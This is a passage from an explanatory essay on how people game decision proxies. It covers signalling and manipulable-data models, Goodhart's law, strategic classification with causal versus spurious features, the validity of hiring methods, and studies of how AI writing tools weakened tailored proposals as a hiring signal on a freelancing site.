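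Számadó is the lead author of all three papers, and many biologists still explain honest signals as handicaps. That dispute doesn't affect decision proxies, because Spence's model already shows that what matters is whether the behaviour is harder for the unqualified. People who are devoted to community service may enjoy volunteering so much that five years of it is no burden. That doesn't make their record easier to fake, because an uncommitted person would still have to give up 2,600 hours. An employer who makes every applicant fill in a tedious 60-page form, by contrast, makes applying harder for everyone, but no harder for the unqualified than for the qualified. The difference can also disappear while the proxy looks the same, as when software lets anyone produce a fluent cover letter.

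### When people differ in gaming ability

Spence's groups separate perfectly because everyone in a group has the same costs. He acknowledged that in practice costs would also vary at random, so an employer could not distinguish people perfectly. An unqualified applicant with a wealthy family may find a feature cheaper to acquire than a qualified one without money.

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model this by letting people differ in two ways. Each person has a natural action, η (eta), which is the value their feature would take if nothing depended on it. They also have a gaming ability, γ (gamma). The decision-maker wants to know η but sees only x, the feature as the person displays it, and puts a weight β (beta) on it. When x rises by one unit, the decision becomes more favourable by β. People respond by choosing

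x = η + mβγ

where m stands for how easy the feature is to manipulate or how much everyone cares about the decision.

The formula follows from assuming that inflating the feature by b costs a person b²/(2mγ). Each further unit then costs b/(mγ) and brings a gain of β, so the person stops when the two are equal, at b = mβγ. Someone with twice the gaming ability inflates the feature twice as much.

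Gaming ability covers more than skill. For a website owner who wants to rank higher in search results, it could be expertise in search engine optimisation, interest in it or money to spend on it. For an online seller, it could be willingness to buy fake reviews, and for a student, access to coaching for a test.

Two students would score 60 and 70 without coaching. If coaching adds ten points to both, they score 70 and 80, and a college that knows this can still work out their uncoached scores. If the weaker student gains 20 points from an excellent tutor while the stronger gains five, they score 80 and 75, and the college ranks them in the wrong order. The error comes from the difference in gaming ability, which the college can't correct for because it sees only the scores.

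### How a perfect proxy loses half its information

The loss is easy to calculate when the two traits are independent, each has variance 1, and m = 1. The displayed feature is then x = η + βγ.

- The variance of x is 1 + β², because the variances of independent quantities add up.
- The covariance of x and η is 1, because γ has nothing to do with η.
- The share of the variance in η that x explains is the covariance squared, divided by the product of the two variances, which gives 1/(1 + β²).

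This share measures accuracy for a score, as error rates do for yes-or-no decisions. At 100%, the decision-maker can work out η exactly from x, and at 0%, a straight-line prediction from x doesn't help estimate η. The same calculation for gaming ability gives β²/(1 + β²).

| Weight on the feature (β) | Variance in natural action explained | Variance in gaming ability explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
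| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% |

When nothing depends on the feature, x equals η and the proxy is perfect. A decision-maker who studied data from that period would conclude that each unit of x is worth a full unit of η, and would set β to 1. As soon as people respond to this rule, x explains only half of the variance in η. (A smaller weight, about 0.59 in this case, would give more accurate decisions.)

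At a weight of 2, the decision-maker learns far more about who is good at gaming than about the quality it wanted to measure. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) likewise find that, in signalling more generally, higher stakes make signals reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. They also show that letting more observers see a feature can make it less informative for those who already use it. For example, if employers and landlords started checking credit scores, people would have more reason to inflate them, and the scores could become less useful to lenders even if lenders hadn't changed their own rules.

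As with the newsletter, a proxy's accuracy before use can't show how well it will resist gaming. In the model, that accuracy is 100% for every value of m and every spread of gaming ability.

The loss can also be small in this model. For independent traits, the feature explains a share 1/(1 + k²β²) of the variance in η, where k is m times the standard deviation of gaming ability, divided by the standard deviation of natural actions. If β is 1, that share is 99% when k is 0.1 and 20% when k is 2. If everyone has the same gaming ability, k is zero and no information is lost, however much they all inflate the feature. The decision-maker only has to raise its pass mark to match.

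The feature's accuracy also depends on who is good at gaming it. If gaming ability has a correlation of ρ (rho) with natural action, and the other values stay as before, the formulas imply that the feature explains (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance at a weight of 1. That is 75% for a correlation of 0.5 and 25% for −0.5. A positive correlation means that people who merit a good decision also find it easier to improve the feature, which is a weaker form of Spence's cost difference. Frankel and Kartik expect a positive correlation in school testing, because well-off students tend to have better preparation and more coaching. They think a negative one is plausible for online sellers, because those who buy fake reviews may also skimp on product quality.

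Two assumptions make the model pessimistic. The first is that all effort put into x is gaming and never improves η, but someone who studies for a test of job skills may acquire the skills. The second is that the decision-maker doesn't value gaming ability itself. A college might value the ability to prepare for a test, because students need it in their courses, and would then lose less when scores partly reflect it.

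### Which part of Goodhart's law this explains

The loss of accuracy in Frankel and Kartik's model is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) explains that the popular version, about a measure that becomes a target, is a 1997 rephrasing by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), attempts to turn Goodhart's remark into a precise mathematical claim began only in recent years.

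Goodhart's wording doesn't specify why the regularity collapses. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise:

- **Regressional:** the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting on the proxy gives disappointing results. A basketball team that drafts players by height alone will get some who are tall but not very good.
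- **Extremal:** the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values.
- **Causal:** the proxy doesn't cause the goal, so changing the proxy may leave the goal as it was.
- **Adversarial:** people game the proxy.

Frankel and Kartik's model explains the adversarial mechanism. It assumes the causal one, since inflating x never changes η, and omits the extremal one. The regressional mechanism arises only from gaming. Without gaming, the proxy is perfectly correlated with the goal, but at a weight of 1, a person whose displayed feature is ten points above average has a natural action only about five points above average.

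The feature remains half as informative as before in the model, so "collapse" is too strong a word. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds that only a very weak form of the law holds when the gap between proxy and goal follows a normal distribution. When very large gaps are more common than that, the law can take a strong form, in which pursuing the proxy does harm. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the gap comes from gaming. If gaming ability varies moderately, a decision-maker who picks the top scorers will still tend to get good people, but if a few people are vastly better at gaming than everyone else, they may take most of the top places.

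### Accuracy at what stakes, and among whom?

Accuracy measured after people knew the rule is better evidence of resistance to gaming, but that accuracy may not last if the stakes rise a lot. Suppose a lender has published its scoring rule, puts a weight of 1 on the score and finds that the score explains 96% of the variance in creditworthiness. In Frankel and Kartik's model with independent traits, k is then at most about 0.2. If the stakes double, the share explained will fall to about 86%, or by less if some of the missing 4% was ordinary measurement error. The lender can therefore reasonably expect the score to stay fairly accurate if it moderately increases the size of its loans. If the stakes rise tenfold, however, the share could fall to about 19%.

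The spread of gaming ability has the same effect as the stakes, because k depends on their product. Suppose the lender measured the score's accuracy before any firm sold advice on raising scores. If every applicant then buys equally effective advice, the lender can adjust its threshold and lose nothing. If only some can afford it and the spread of gaming ability doubles, the share again falls from 96% to about 86%, even though the lender's rule and loan sizes have not changed. High accuracy therefore implies resistance to gaming only if the stakes are similar to those when accuracy was measured and people's gaming ability varies no more than it did then.

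## What does a causal link between proxy and quality protect against?

Cofone and Strandburg attribute a proxy's accuracy to a causal connection with the ideal criterion. The proxy may help cause the criterion, the criterion may help cause the proxy, or a third factor may influence both. If the proxy helps cause the criterion, a person who deliberately changes the proxy can come to merit the decision. Otherwise, changing the proxy alone does not affect the criterion, and only the effort or expense of the change deters gaming.

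### Four kinds of link

- **The feature causes the criterion.** A higher income makes it easier to repay a loan. An applicant who takes a better-paid job to impress the lender becomes a safer borrower, which is genuine improvement.
- **The criterion causes the feature.** Devotion to community service leads people to volunteer. Someone who forces herself to volunteer for five years is probably no more devoted at the end, so only the time it takes protects the NGO's rule.
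- **The feature and the criterion share a cause.** *Strategic Classification* gives the example of books in the home, which correlate strongly with success at school. Presumably some parents both buy books and help with schoolwork. Parents who fill an attic with unread books before an admissions decision do nothing for the child's learning.
- **The two coincide incidentally.** The gang's hideout is an example, since the gang can move without changing anything else about itself.

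The categories overlap. Gang membership causes visits to the hideout, and the link counts as incidental only because the gang can easily break it. Volunteering may also make some people more devoted, in which case causation runs both ways.

A test of job skills is of the second kind, because skill causes the score. Yet people who respond to a good test often improve, because learning the skills is the easiest way to pass. To predict how people will respond to a rule, a decision-maker therefore has to know what causes what and the easiest way to get the feature.

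### Two meanings of "causal"

Cofone and Strandburg call a proxy causally connected to the criterion when it is hard to have one without the other. They count causation in either direction, and in their main examples, the skills test and the volunteering record, the criterion causes the proxy.

Computer scientists who study strategic classification usually call a feature causal only if changing it changes the outcome. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) illustrates this with a software company that looks at applicants' contributions to open-source projects. If contributing teaches people to program, an applicant who contributes more to get the job becomes a better programmer, so the feature is causal in this narrower sense. It isn't if skilled programmers contribute more only because they are skilled, since contributing more then doesn't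 improve an applicant's programming.

A five-year volunteering record is thus causally connected to devotion in the lawyers' sense but non-causal in the computer scientists' sense. A theorem in favour of causal features and a warning about non-causal ones therefore neither support nor refute Cofone and Strandburg's thesis about such a record.

### When every response is gaming

In the game that *Strategic Classification* studies, true labels never change. The decision-maker is called the Jury, and the decision subject is called the Contestant. The Contestant moves to whichever profile is easiest to reach among those the Jury accepts, provided that acceptance is worth the effort.

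Suppose that children from homes with more than 100 books do well at a school and others don't. A place is worth £2,000 to every family, and a book costs £10. If the school announces a requirement of 100 books, a family with none can meet it for £1,000, so everyone qualifies. If it requires 300, only families that already have more than 100 can meet the requirement for less than £2,000. The school then admits exactly the children it wanted, although their families may have to spend almost £2,000 on books they don't need.

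The solution works for separable costs, where each profile has a cost and moving from one profile to another costs the difference. Under such costs, even an elaborate rule ends up accepting exactly the people whose original features were costly enough, so the best published rule is a cutoff on cost. This supports Cofone and Strandburg's emphasis on cost, but it means that no published rule will work well if the costly features reveal little about the criterion. The book example also depends on every family valuing a place equally. For costs in general, finding a rule close to the best one is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

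Raising the cutoff this far is too strict if some of the response is improvement. For a single feature, *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* proves that the most accurate cutoff lies at or between the cutoff that ignores people's responses and the one that treats them all as gaming. The proof assumes that a feature predicts the outcome equally well after people change it.

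### Inducing study instead of cheating

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan ask when a decision-maker can get people to put effort into improving. In their main example, a teacher sees only a test mark and a homework mark. Students divide a fixed amount of effort between studying, cheating on the test and copying homework answers.

Suppose an hour of study adds two points to both the test mark and the homework mark, an hour of cheating adds three points to the test mark alone, and an hour of copying adds three to the homework mark alone. Each trick raises its target mark faster than studying does. But if each mark counts for half the grade, an hour of study adds two points to the grade and an hour of either trick adds only 1.5. If marks rise in proportion to effort, studying raises the grade fastest whenever each mark counts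 for between a third and two thirds of it.

This breaks down if the tricks are too effective. If an hour of cheating or copying added five points, a student could replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of each, get the same marks and have 12 minutes left over. No weighting can then make students study. In general, the teacher can induce students to spend all their effort on studying if and only if

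(study's effect on the test ÷ cheating's effect) + (study's effect on homework ÷ copying's effect) ≥ 1.

The sum is 2/3 + 2/3 in the first case and 2/5 + 2/5 in the second. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that a simple weighted sum can induce any division of effort that some rule rewarding higher marks can induce.

In this example, both marks are effects of knowledge, and each is easy to fake on its own. The protection comes from knowledge raising both at once, and it depends on students understanding how the grade works. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) drops that assumption and models people who may not fully understand the classifier or how the features affect one another. They might cheat even when studying would serve them better.

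Repeated testing can also favour improvement. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, assume that gaming always takes less effort per point than improvement, so someone who thinks only about the next test will game it. But people keep part of what they learn for later tests, whereas they have to game each test afresh. Suppose each test requires a score of 10, a point of improvement takes 2 units of effort, a point of gaming takes 1, and people retain 80% of their skill between tests. Someone who always games spends 10 units on every test. Someone who learns spends 20 on the first test but only 4 on each later one, and by the third has spent less in total (28 units against 30).

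In the full model, people move up and down a series of levels, each harder and better rewarded than the last. Huang and colleagues show that if the difficulty rises in suitably small steps, a person who never games can do better in the long run than one who never improves. But if the steps are badly chosen, completely unqualified people can reach very high levels.

### Why designing for improvement requires causal knowledge

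The teacher in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example knows that studying produces knowledge and copying doesn't, but in many real cases nobody is sure which behaviors produce the desired quality. For example, Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't raise productivity, even though it seems like it would.

They define the improvement a rule produces as the average outcome after people respond minus the average before. If the difference is positive, the rule incentivises improvement; otherwise, it incentivises gaming. Because the measure averages over the whole population, a rule can count as incentivising improvement even when many individuals game it.

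Their main theorem concerns a decision-maker who knows which variables are directly linked but not which way the causation runs. Suppose this decision-maker had a method that always found an improvement-inducing rule when one existed. They could apply it to a pair of linked variables, such as open-source contributions and skill, specifying that people can change only their contributions. If the method finds a rule that raises skill, contributions cause skill. If it finds none, skill causes contributions. Repeating this for every linked pair would reveal the direction of every link.

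Data about past applicants generally can't determine those causal directions, so a method that always succeeds needs causal knowledge from another source. The theorem assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect. Experiments can supply the missing knowledge, so the theorem doesn't rule out good incentives.

Knowing the causal directions still isn't enough. Another of their examples can be read as describing a skills test, where practice causes skill and skill causes the score. The employer rewards only the score, at one unit per point. Changing practice by p and the score by s costs a person ½(kp² + 2cps + ks²), where k² − c² = 1. The person's best response is p = −c and s = k, and skill also changes by −c.

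| How practice affects the cost of a higher score | Change in skill | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Makes it cheaper (c = −0.75) | +0.75 | +1.25 |
| No effect (c = 0) | 0 | +1 |
| Makes it dearer (c = 0.75) | −0.75 | +1.25 |

The causal graph is the same in all three rows. In the first row, people practise more because practice makes a higher score easier to get, as with a good skills test. In the last row, they neglect practice to learn tricks, so the test makes them worse at the job.

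### When a rule based on causes makes no errors

*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) extended the Jury's game to cases where changing a feature can change the outcome. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) ask when it is best to use only causal features in such cases.

Góis and colleagues use a causal graph with three arrows. A causal feature, such as income, affects whether a borrower repays. A hidden factor, such as socioeconomic background, affects both repayment and another feature, such as education. Education doesn't affect repayment in this graph, but it predicts repayment because both depend on background. They call a feature like education spurious. Each applicant has an effort budget δ (delta), which equals the value of a favourable decision, and will spend no more than that to get one.

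At some incomes, whether a person repays depends on their background. Above this ambiguous zone everyone repays, and below it nobody does. The theorem states that a rule using only causal features can make no errors at all after people respond, if these conditions hold:

- Income and background fully determine repayment, with no role for luck.
- The effect of income is continuous, and more income never turns a borrower who would repay into one who wouldn't.
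- Everyone in the ambiguous zone could get above it with a limited amount of effort.
- People know the rule, and the cost of changing their features is the distance they move.
- The budget δ is at least as large as the greatest distance from the ambiguous zone to safety.

The lender sets the cutoff at the top of the ambiguous zone. Everyone in the zone then raises their income to the cutoff and becomes a borrower who will repay. People below the zone either rise to the cutoff too and repay, or stay where they are and the lender rightly refuses them. An even larger budget does no harm. Higher stakes made the proxy less informative in Frankel and Kartik's model, but effort in that model never improved the quality the decision-maker cared about.

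If luck also affects repayment, there may be no income at which everyone repays, and the guarantee of zero error no longer holds. Góis and colleagues prove a weaker result for a lender who estimates probabilities of repayment from past data. They measure error by cross-entropy, a penalty that grows without limit as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. Part of the penalty comes from missing information about background, and another part, the transfer error, comes from applying an old relationship to people who have since changed their features.

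The best causal-only model has no transfer error, because income affects repayment in the same way as before, so its total penalty has an upper limit. A model that also uses education has more information about background, but its transfer error has no upper limit, because people can change their education without changing their background. This is the worst case, and the model with education may still do better in practice. A single very confident mistake can make the penalty huge, so an unlimited penalty doesn't mean an unlimited number of bad loans.

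### A loan rule that gets worse when people respond

In an example from Góis and colleagues, a spurious feature helps before a rule takes effect and hurts afterwards. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, with income scores spread evenly from −1 to 1. Half of them have a hidden advantage, such as relatives who would help in a crisis. People with the advantage repay if their income score is at least −0.5, and the others repay if it is at least 0. Education scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2 among people with the advantage and from −1 to 1 among the rest.

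The most accurate straight-line rule on past data approves anyone whose income score is at least −0.138 − 0.224 × education. It makes 77 errors, whereas an income-only rule with a cutoff of 0 makes 125. Education helps because it is a clue to the hidden advantage.

Now applicants learn the rule and can raise their income and education scores by up to 0.5 points in total. A point of education counts for less than a quarter as much as a point of income, so they raise their incomes. For example, a woman without the hidden advantage has an income score of −0.4 and an education score of 0.5. The rule approves her once her income score reaches −0.25, so she raises it to that level, gets the loan and defaults, because she needed a score of 0 to repay. Under the income-only rule, she would have raised her income score to 0 and repaid.

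The table counts errors per 1,000 applicants. Góis and colleagues report the middle column's figures of 162 for the fitted rule and zero for the income-only rule. The other figures follow from their set-up.

| Rule | Nobody responds | Education costs as much as income | Education costs a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Income and education, fitted to past data** | 77 | 162 | 375 |
| **Income and education, with a bar 0.362 higher** | 181 | 14 | 342 |
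| **Income only, cutoff at 0** | 125 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, nobody changes their education. The first rule fails there because its bar was right for people who hadn't responded to it but is too low for people who do just enough to meet it. Raising the bar removes most of the errors, even if the lender keeps education in the rule.

The last column shows what happens if applicants can also fake the spurious feature cheaply, for instance by buying certificates from a diploma mill. Under the first rule, everyone gets a loan but nobody earns more, so the 375 applicants who would have defaulted without faking still default. A higher bar hardly helps, but dropping education from the rule solves the problem.

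Dropping education isn't enough if the cutoff is wrong. On past data, every income cutoff between −0.5 and 0 makes the same 125 errors, so the lender can't use those data to choose among them. With a cutoff of −0.25, applicants would stop at −0.25, and about 188 of them would get loans and default, a worse result than under the original rule, which used education.

### What dropping spurious features costs

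If no applicants respond to the rule, the income-only rule makes 48 more errors than the fitted rule, and all of its errors are refusals of people who would have repaid. The fitted rule remains more accurate until the effort budget reaches about 0.15. A lender who anticipates the response can keep using education at larger budgets, but Góis and colleagues find that the best straight-line rule switches abruptly to income alone when the budget reaches a third.

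It also matters which feature is easier to change. In their simulations, a model that used the spurious feature did much worse than one that used only the causal feature when the spurious feature was far easier to change. When the causal feature was far easier to change, the model with the spurious feature did slightly better, because people didn't change that feature and it remained a good indicator of the hidden factor. So dropping the spurious feature is safer for a lender who doesn't know which feature people will change, though it can make the model less accurate.

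Borrowers may also prefer the stricter rule. In the loan example, approval is worth 0.5 to an applicant. If getting a loan and defaulting harms them by about 0.43 or more, applicants do better on average under the income-only rule, even though it approves fewer of them (75% against 87%).

All of this evidence comes from mathematics and simulation. Góis and colleagues took incomes and ages from a real credit dataset but simulated the repayments, since nobody can observe whether the same borrower would have repaid with a different income. Their spurious feature was age, which real applicants can misreport but not change.

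Their graph also has no feature that the outcome causes, such as a test score that reflects skill. An NGO looking for devoted staff may be able to observe only features of this kind. If it dropped every feature that doesn't cause devotion, it might have nothing left to judge applicants by, so it has to rely on features that are hard to fake.

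## What has hiring shown?

Most employers are in the NGO's position, because many of the features they can observe, such as test scores and written applications, are effects of ability, not causes of it. Psychologists have measured how well these features predict performance, so we can check whether the better predictors are also harder to fake. Economists have studied a job platform where one useful feature became almost effortless to copy within a few months.

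### How well selection methods predict performance

The validity of a selection method is the correlation between people's scores and their job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores are useless for predicting performance, and a validity of 1 means they predict it perfectly.

The most widely cited figures come from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, which reported a correlation of 0.51 between ability test scores and job performance. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that many of these figures are too high because of a faulty correction. An employer that hires by a test never sees how the low scorers would have performed, so the correlation among its hires understates how well the test would sort all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upward. But about 80% of the studies tested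 current employees, whom employers had chosen by other means. Few low scorers were missing from those samples, yet earlier summaries often adjusted the correlations as if many were.

The table gives the revised estimates. The third column shows the validity a method should exceed in about nine out of ten settings. The last column is an inference from how each method works.

| Method | Validity | Exceeded in nine settings out of ten | How an unqualified applicant might pass |
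|---|---|---|---|
| **Structured interview** (same planned questions for everyone) | 0.42 | 0.18 | Rehearse or invent answers |
| **Job-knowledge test** | 0.40 | 0.23 | Learn the material, or get the questions in advance |
| **Biodata, empirically keyed** (questions about a person's history) | 0.38 | 0.26 | Misreport anything the employer can't check |
| **Work sample** | 0.33 | 0.21 | Practise the task, or have someone else do it |
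| **Ability test** | 0.31 | 0.13 | Practise similar questions |
| **Integrity test** | 0.31 | 0.05 | Choose the answers that look honest |
| **Conscientiousness questionnaire** | 0.21 | 0.02 | Choose the answers that look diligent |
| **Unstructured interview** | 0.19 | −0.01 | Make a good impression |
| **Years of experience** | 0.07 | −0.07 | Lie, if the employer doesn't check |

The figure for ability tests is the most contested. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts it at only 0.22 in data from this century, while *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) argues for continuing to use such tests. There is also disagreement about how much to adjust raw correlations. According to *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, Sackett and colleagues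 favour increases of up to 30%, and their critics favour increases of 30% to more than 70%. A larger correction would raise many of the figures in the table and could change their order.

None of these methods is a high-quality proxy. If scores and performance both follow a normal distribution and an employer hires the half of a large applicant pool that scores highest in a structured interview, about 64% of its hires will be in the top half of performers. Picking at random would give 50%, and a conscientiousness questionnaire would give 57%. Hiring can therefore show whether better proxies resist gaming more than worse ones do, but not whether a nearly perfect proxy resists gaming.

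Most of the accuracy figures also come from employees who took a test for a study. They already had the job, so they had little reason to fake. The figures are therefore closer to a proxy's accuracy before it affects hiring decisions than after.

### Are the better methods harder to fake?

In hiring, the more accurate proxies tend to be harder to game. Job-knowledge tests and work samples are near the top of the table, and an applicant who can't do the job will struggle with both. Conscientiousness questionnaires are near the bottom, and applicants can tick "I always finish what I start" whether or not it is true. Sackett and colleagues describe the general pattern as a victory for samples over signs. A sample is a piece of the job itself, such as a repair task for a mechanic, while a sign is a trait the employer believes will help, such as conscientiousness. Samples predict better on average,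 and they seem harder to fake for the reason Cofone and Strandburg give for skills tests.

Sackett and colleagues note that applicants can improve their scores on work samples and knowledge tests through study and practice more readily than they can change their cognitive ability or personality. They consider this an advantage, because an employer can tell rejected candidates what to work on before they try again. But the employer needs new questions for each attempt, so that nobody can pass by memorising the old ones.

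Several hiring methods don't fit the tendency for accurate proxies to be hard to game. Years of experience are hard to fake if the employer checks references, but they predict almost nothing about job performance. Integrity tests are as valid as ability tests, even though many of them simply ask people about their honesty. Structured interviews have the highest validity, yet an applicant can prepare a story for "tell me about a time when you solved a conflict", and the interviewer may have no way to check it.

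Biodata questionnaires are the most awkward exception. An employer can score them with a rational key, which gives points for answers that the designer thinks are relevant to the job, or an empirical key, which gives points for whichever answers went with good performance among earlier workers, whether or not anyone knows why. The empirical key is much more valid (0.38 against 0.22). But some of the answers it rewards may be like subscribing to the charity newsletter, which predicted devotion only because nobody had a reason to subscribe for show. In that case, publishing the key would reduce the empirical version's accuracy more than the rational version's. How much accuracy it would lose depends on how many of the scored answers an employer can verify.

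Selection methods that are hard to fake can also disadvantage some groups. On average, White test-takers outscore Black test-takers by 0.79 standard deviations on ability tests, 0.67 on work samples and 0.54 on job-knowledge tests, compared with 0.23 in structured interviews and roughly zero on conscientiousness questionnaires. A gap in scores doesn't necessarily mean that a method makes more errors about one group than the other, but an employer who chose methods only because they were hard to fake would probably hire fewer Black applicants.

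### What happens to personality tests when a job is at stake

*A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) combined 33 studies that compared job applicants' scores on personality questionnaires with other people's. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.11 higher on extraversion. The pattern was substantially different for some jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants inflate the traits they think the employer wants.

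Comparing applicants with other people has a weakness, because the two groups may really differ. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* avoids this by combining 20 studies in which the same people took a test once as applicants and once with little at stake. Their scores as applicants were moderately higher and slightly less spread out. Leaving measurement error aside, the spread can only shrink if low scorers raise their scores more than high scorers do. This is partly unavoidable, since someone who already ticks the top box can't go higher, but it narrows the differences the employer wants to see.

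People also exaggerate by different amounts. *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* cites an estimate that 32% of American job applicants exaggerate their good qualities. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* points out that unequal exaggeration changes the order of the applicants and therefore who gets the job. Frankel and Kartik's model predicts this loss.

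Loy, Christiansen and colleagues found in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings* that personality tests consistently predicted performance better when little was at stake, though they are weak proxies even then. Cofone and Strandburg would expect both results from a feature that is easy to display.

How easily applicants can fake a questionnaire depends on its format as well as the trait it measures. In a forced-choice test, applicants have to choose between statements such as "I am punctual" and "I am good with people", so they can't claim every virtue. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* found that high stakes inflated scores on such tests by an effect size of only 0.06, though lower inflation doesn't guarantee better prediction.

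### Ninety seconds of writing

The comparison of methods is limited because interviews differ from questionnaires in many ways besides how easy they are to fake. A better test would keep the proxy, the jobs and the people roughly the same and change only how much effort faking takes. The arrival of language models came close to providing such a test for written applications.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site added a tool that wrote a proposal with one click. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

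The proxy is how closely a proposal is tailored to the job. Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the freelancer had understood the task and whether the English was clear. The five criteria about tailoring counted double, and a proposal copied almost entirely from the freelancer's earlier ones got no credit on those five. Total scores ranged from 0 to 18. They also measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying.

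Before ChatGPT, tailoring was a useful guide:

- **Employers paid for it.** A proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a freelancer's chance of being hired by as much as a $26 lower price did. Prices ranged from $30 to $250.
- **It reflected effort.** The same freelancer wrote more tailored proposals when she spent longer on them.
- **It predicted good work.** Among the freelancers whom employers hired, each extra point went with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating.

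Freelancers spent an average of about 90 seconds reading the post and writing the proposal. Even that little effort could deter people, because a single application was worth so little. Each job drew about 29 applications and the average winning price was $113, so an average application was worth at most about $3.90, before counting the work itself. Someone who applies for dozens of jobs may well decide that careful reading isn't worth the time, especially if she is unlikely to do the job well.

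Galdin and Silbert estimate that tailoring had a correlation of 0.55 with ability. They couldn't observe ability, so they inferred it from freelancers' prices and effort, using a model that assumes, as Spence's does, that abler people find the effort easier. The 0.55 therefore depends partly on that assumption, but the link with five-star ratings doesn't depend on the model.

After the tools arrived, proposals written with the site's own tool averaged 11.9 points for tailoring, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. By the spring of 2024, employers valued one standard deviation more tailoring only as much as a price about $15 lower. Tailoring no longer predicted a five-star rating, but the time a freelancer spent on the application still did, almost as well as before. So careful applicants were still better workers, but employers could no longer recognise them by their proposals.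 Among proposals written with the site's tool, those that took more time scored slightly lower for tailoring.

Even a correlation of 0.55 makes tailoring a middling proxy, and Cofone and Strandburg expect gaming to matter for middling proxies, so this case is consistent with that part of their thesis. But tailoring was also connected to ability in the way they describe, through behaviour that was harder for less able freelancers, and this didn't protect it. Its accuracy in 2022 was a good guide to how hard it was to fake that year, but not to how hard it would be two years later, because the difference in difficulty depended on the writing technology that freelancers had at the time.

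### A market without the signal

Galdin and Silbert used their model to estimate how losing this signal affects a market. They simulated the site as it was before ChatGPT, but without written proposals, so employers could see only prices and other observable characteristics, such as a freelancer's reputation and country.

In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers have little other information about ability, since observable characteristics account for only about 3% of its variation. More able freelancers also tend to have higher costs of doing the work, so they do worse when price matters more.

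The total damage is smaller than you might expect from the reshuffling. The share of jobs that employers fill falls by 1.5%, wages fall by 5%, and the combined gains to employers and freelancers fall by 1%. Employers gain very slightly, because lower wages more than make up for weaker workers. When a proxy stops working, most of the harm therefore falls on the people it used to identify correctly.

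### What a real rollout did

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied the launch of the same writing tool on Freelancer.com but did not simulate a market. They used 5.8 million applications for 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from three months before the launch to five months after it. They measured tailoring more simply, by how many distinctive words a proposal shared with the job post.

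Only members on the more expensive plans could use the tool, so Cui and colleagues could compare how proposals changed among freelancers with and without access. Using the tool raised tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations. Access helped people who had previously written generic proposals more than those who already tailored theirs, which narrowed the gap between them. (GPT-4 had come out only a month earlier, and the estimates assume that its effect had settled by the time the tool arrived.)

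Across the whole market, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations with an applicant) weakened by 51.8%, and the link with job offers disappeared. Employers who had recently hired on the site discounted tailoring more than newcomers did.

Freelancers who wrote their own proposals also got less credit for tailoring them. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36% for applications written without the site's tool, compared with 70% for those written with it. Some freelancers who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT, but employers who can't tell whose tailoring is faked have to discount it for everyone.

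Employers relied more on reputation instead. The site calculates a reputation score for each freelancer from past jobs and reviews. The link between this score and callbacks grew by 22%, but its link with final offers didn't change. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work.

A simulated loss of the signal reshuffles the market, but a real one leaves hiring unchanged. These results conflict less than they appear to, for several reasons.

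The simulation predicts only a 1.5% fall in hiring, which would be easy to miss in real data. It predicts large effects on who gets the jobs, but Cui and colleagues did not estimate the ability of the people hired, so their results don't rule out that the same number of jobs went to weaker freelancers.

The two studies also remove different amounts of information. The simulation removes written proposals for everybody, whereas in the rollout freelancers used the site's tool for only 17% of applications, and the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by about half. Even a generated proposal could reveal some effort. When freelancers spent about three minutes longer than usual editing one, their chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 0.44%. That is a correlation, and freelancers may edit more when a job suits them.

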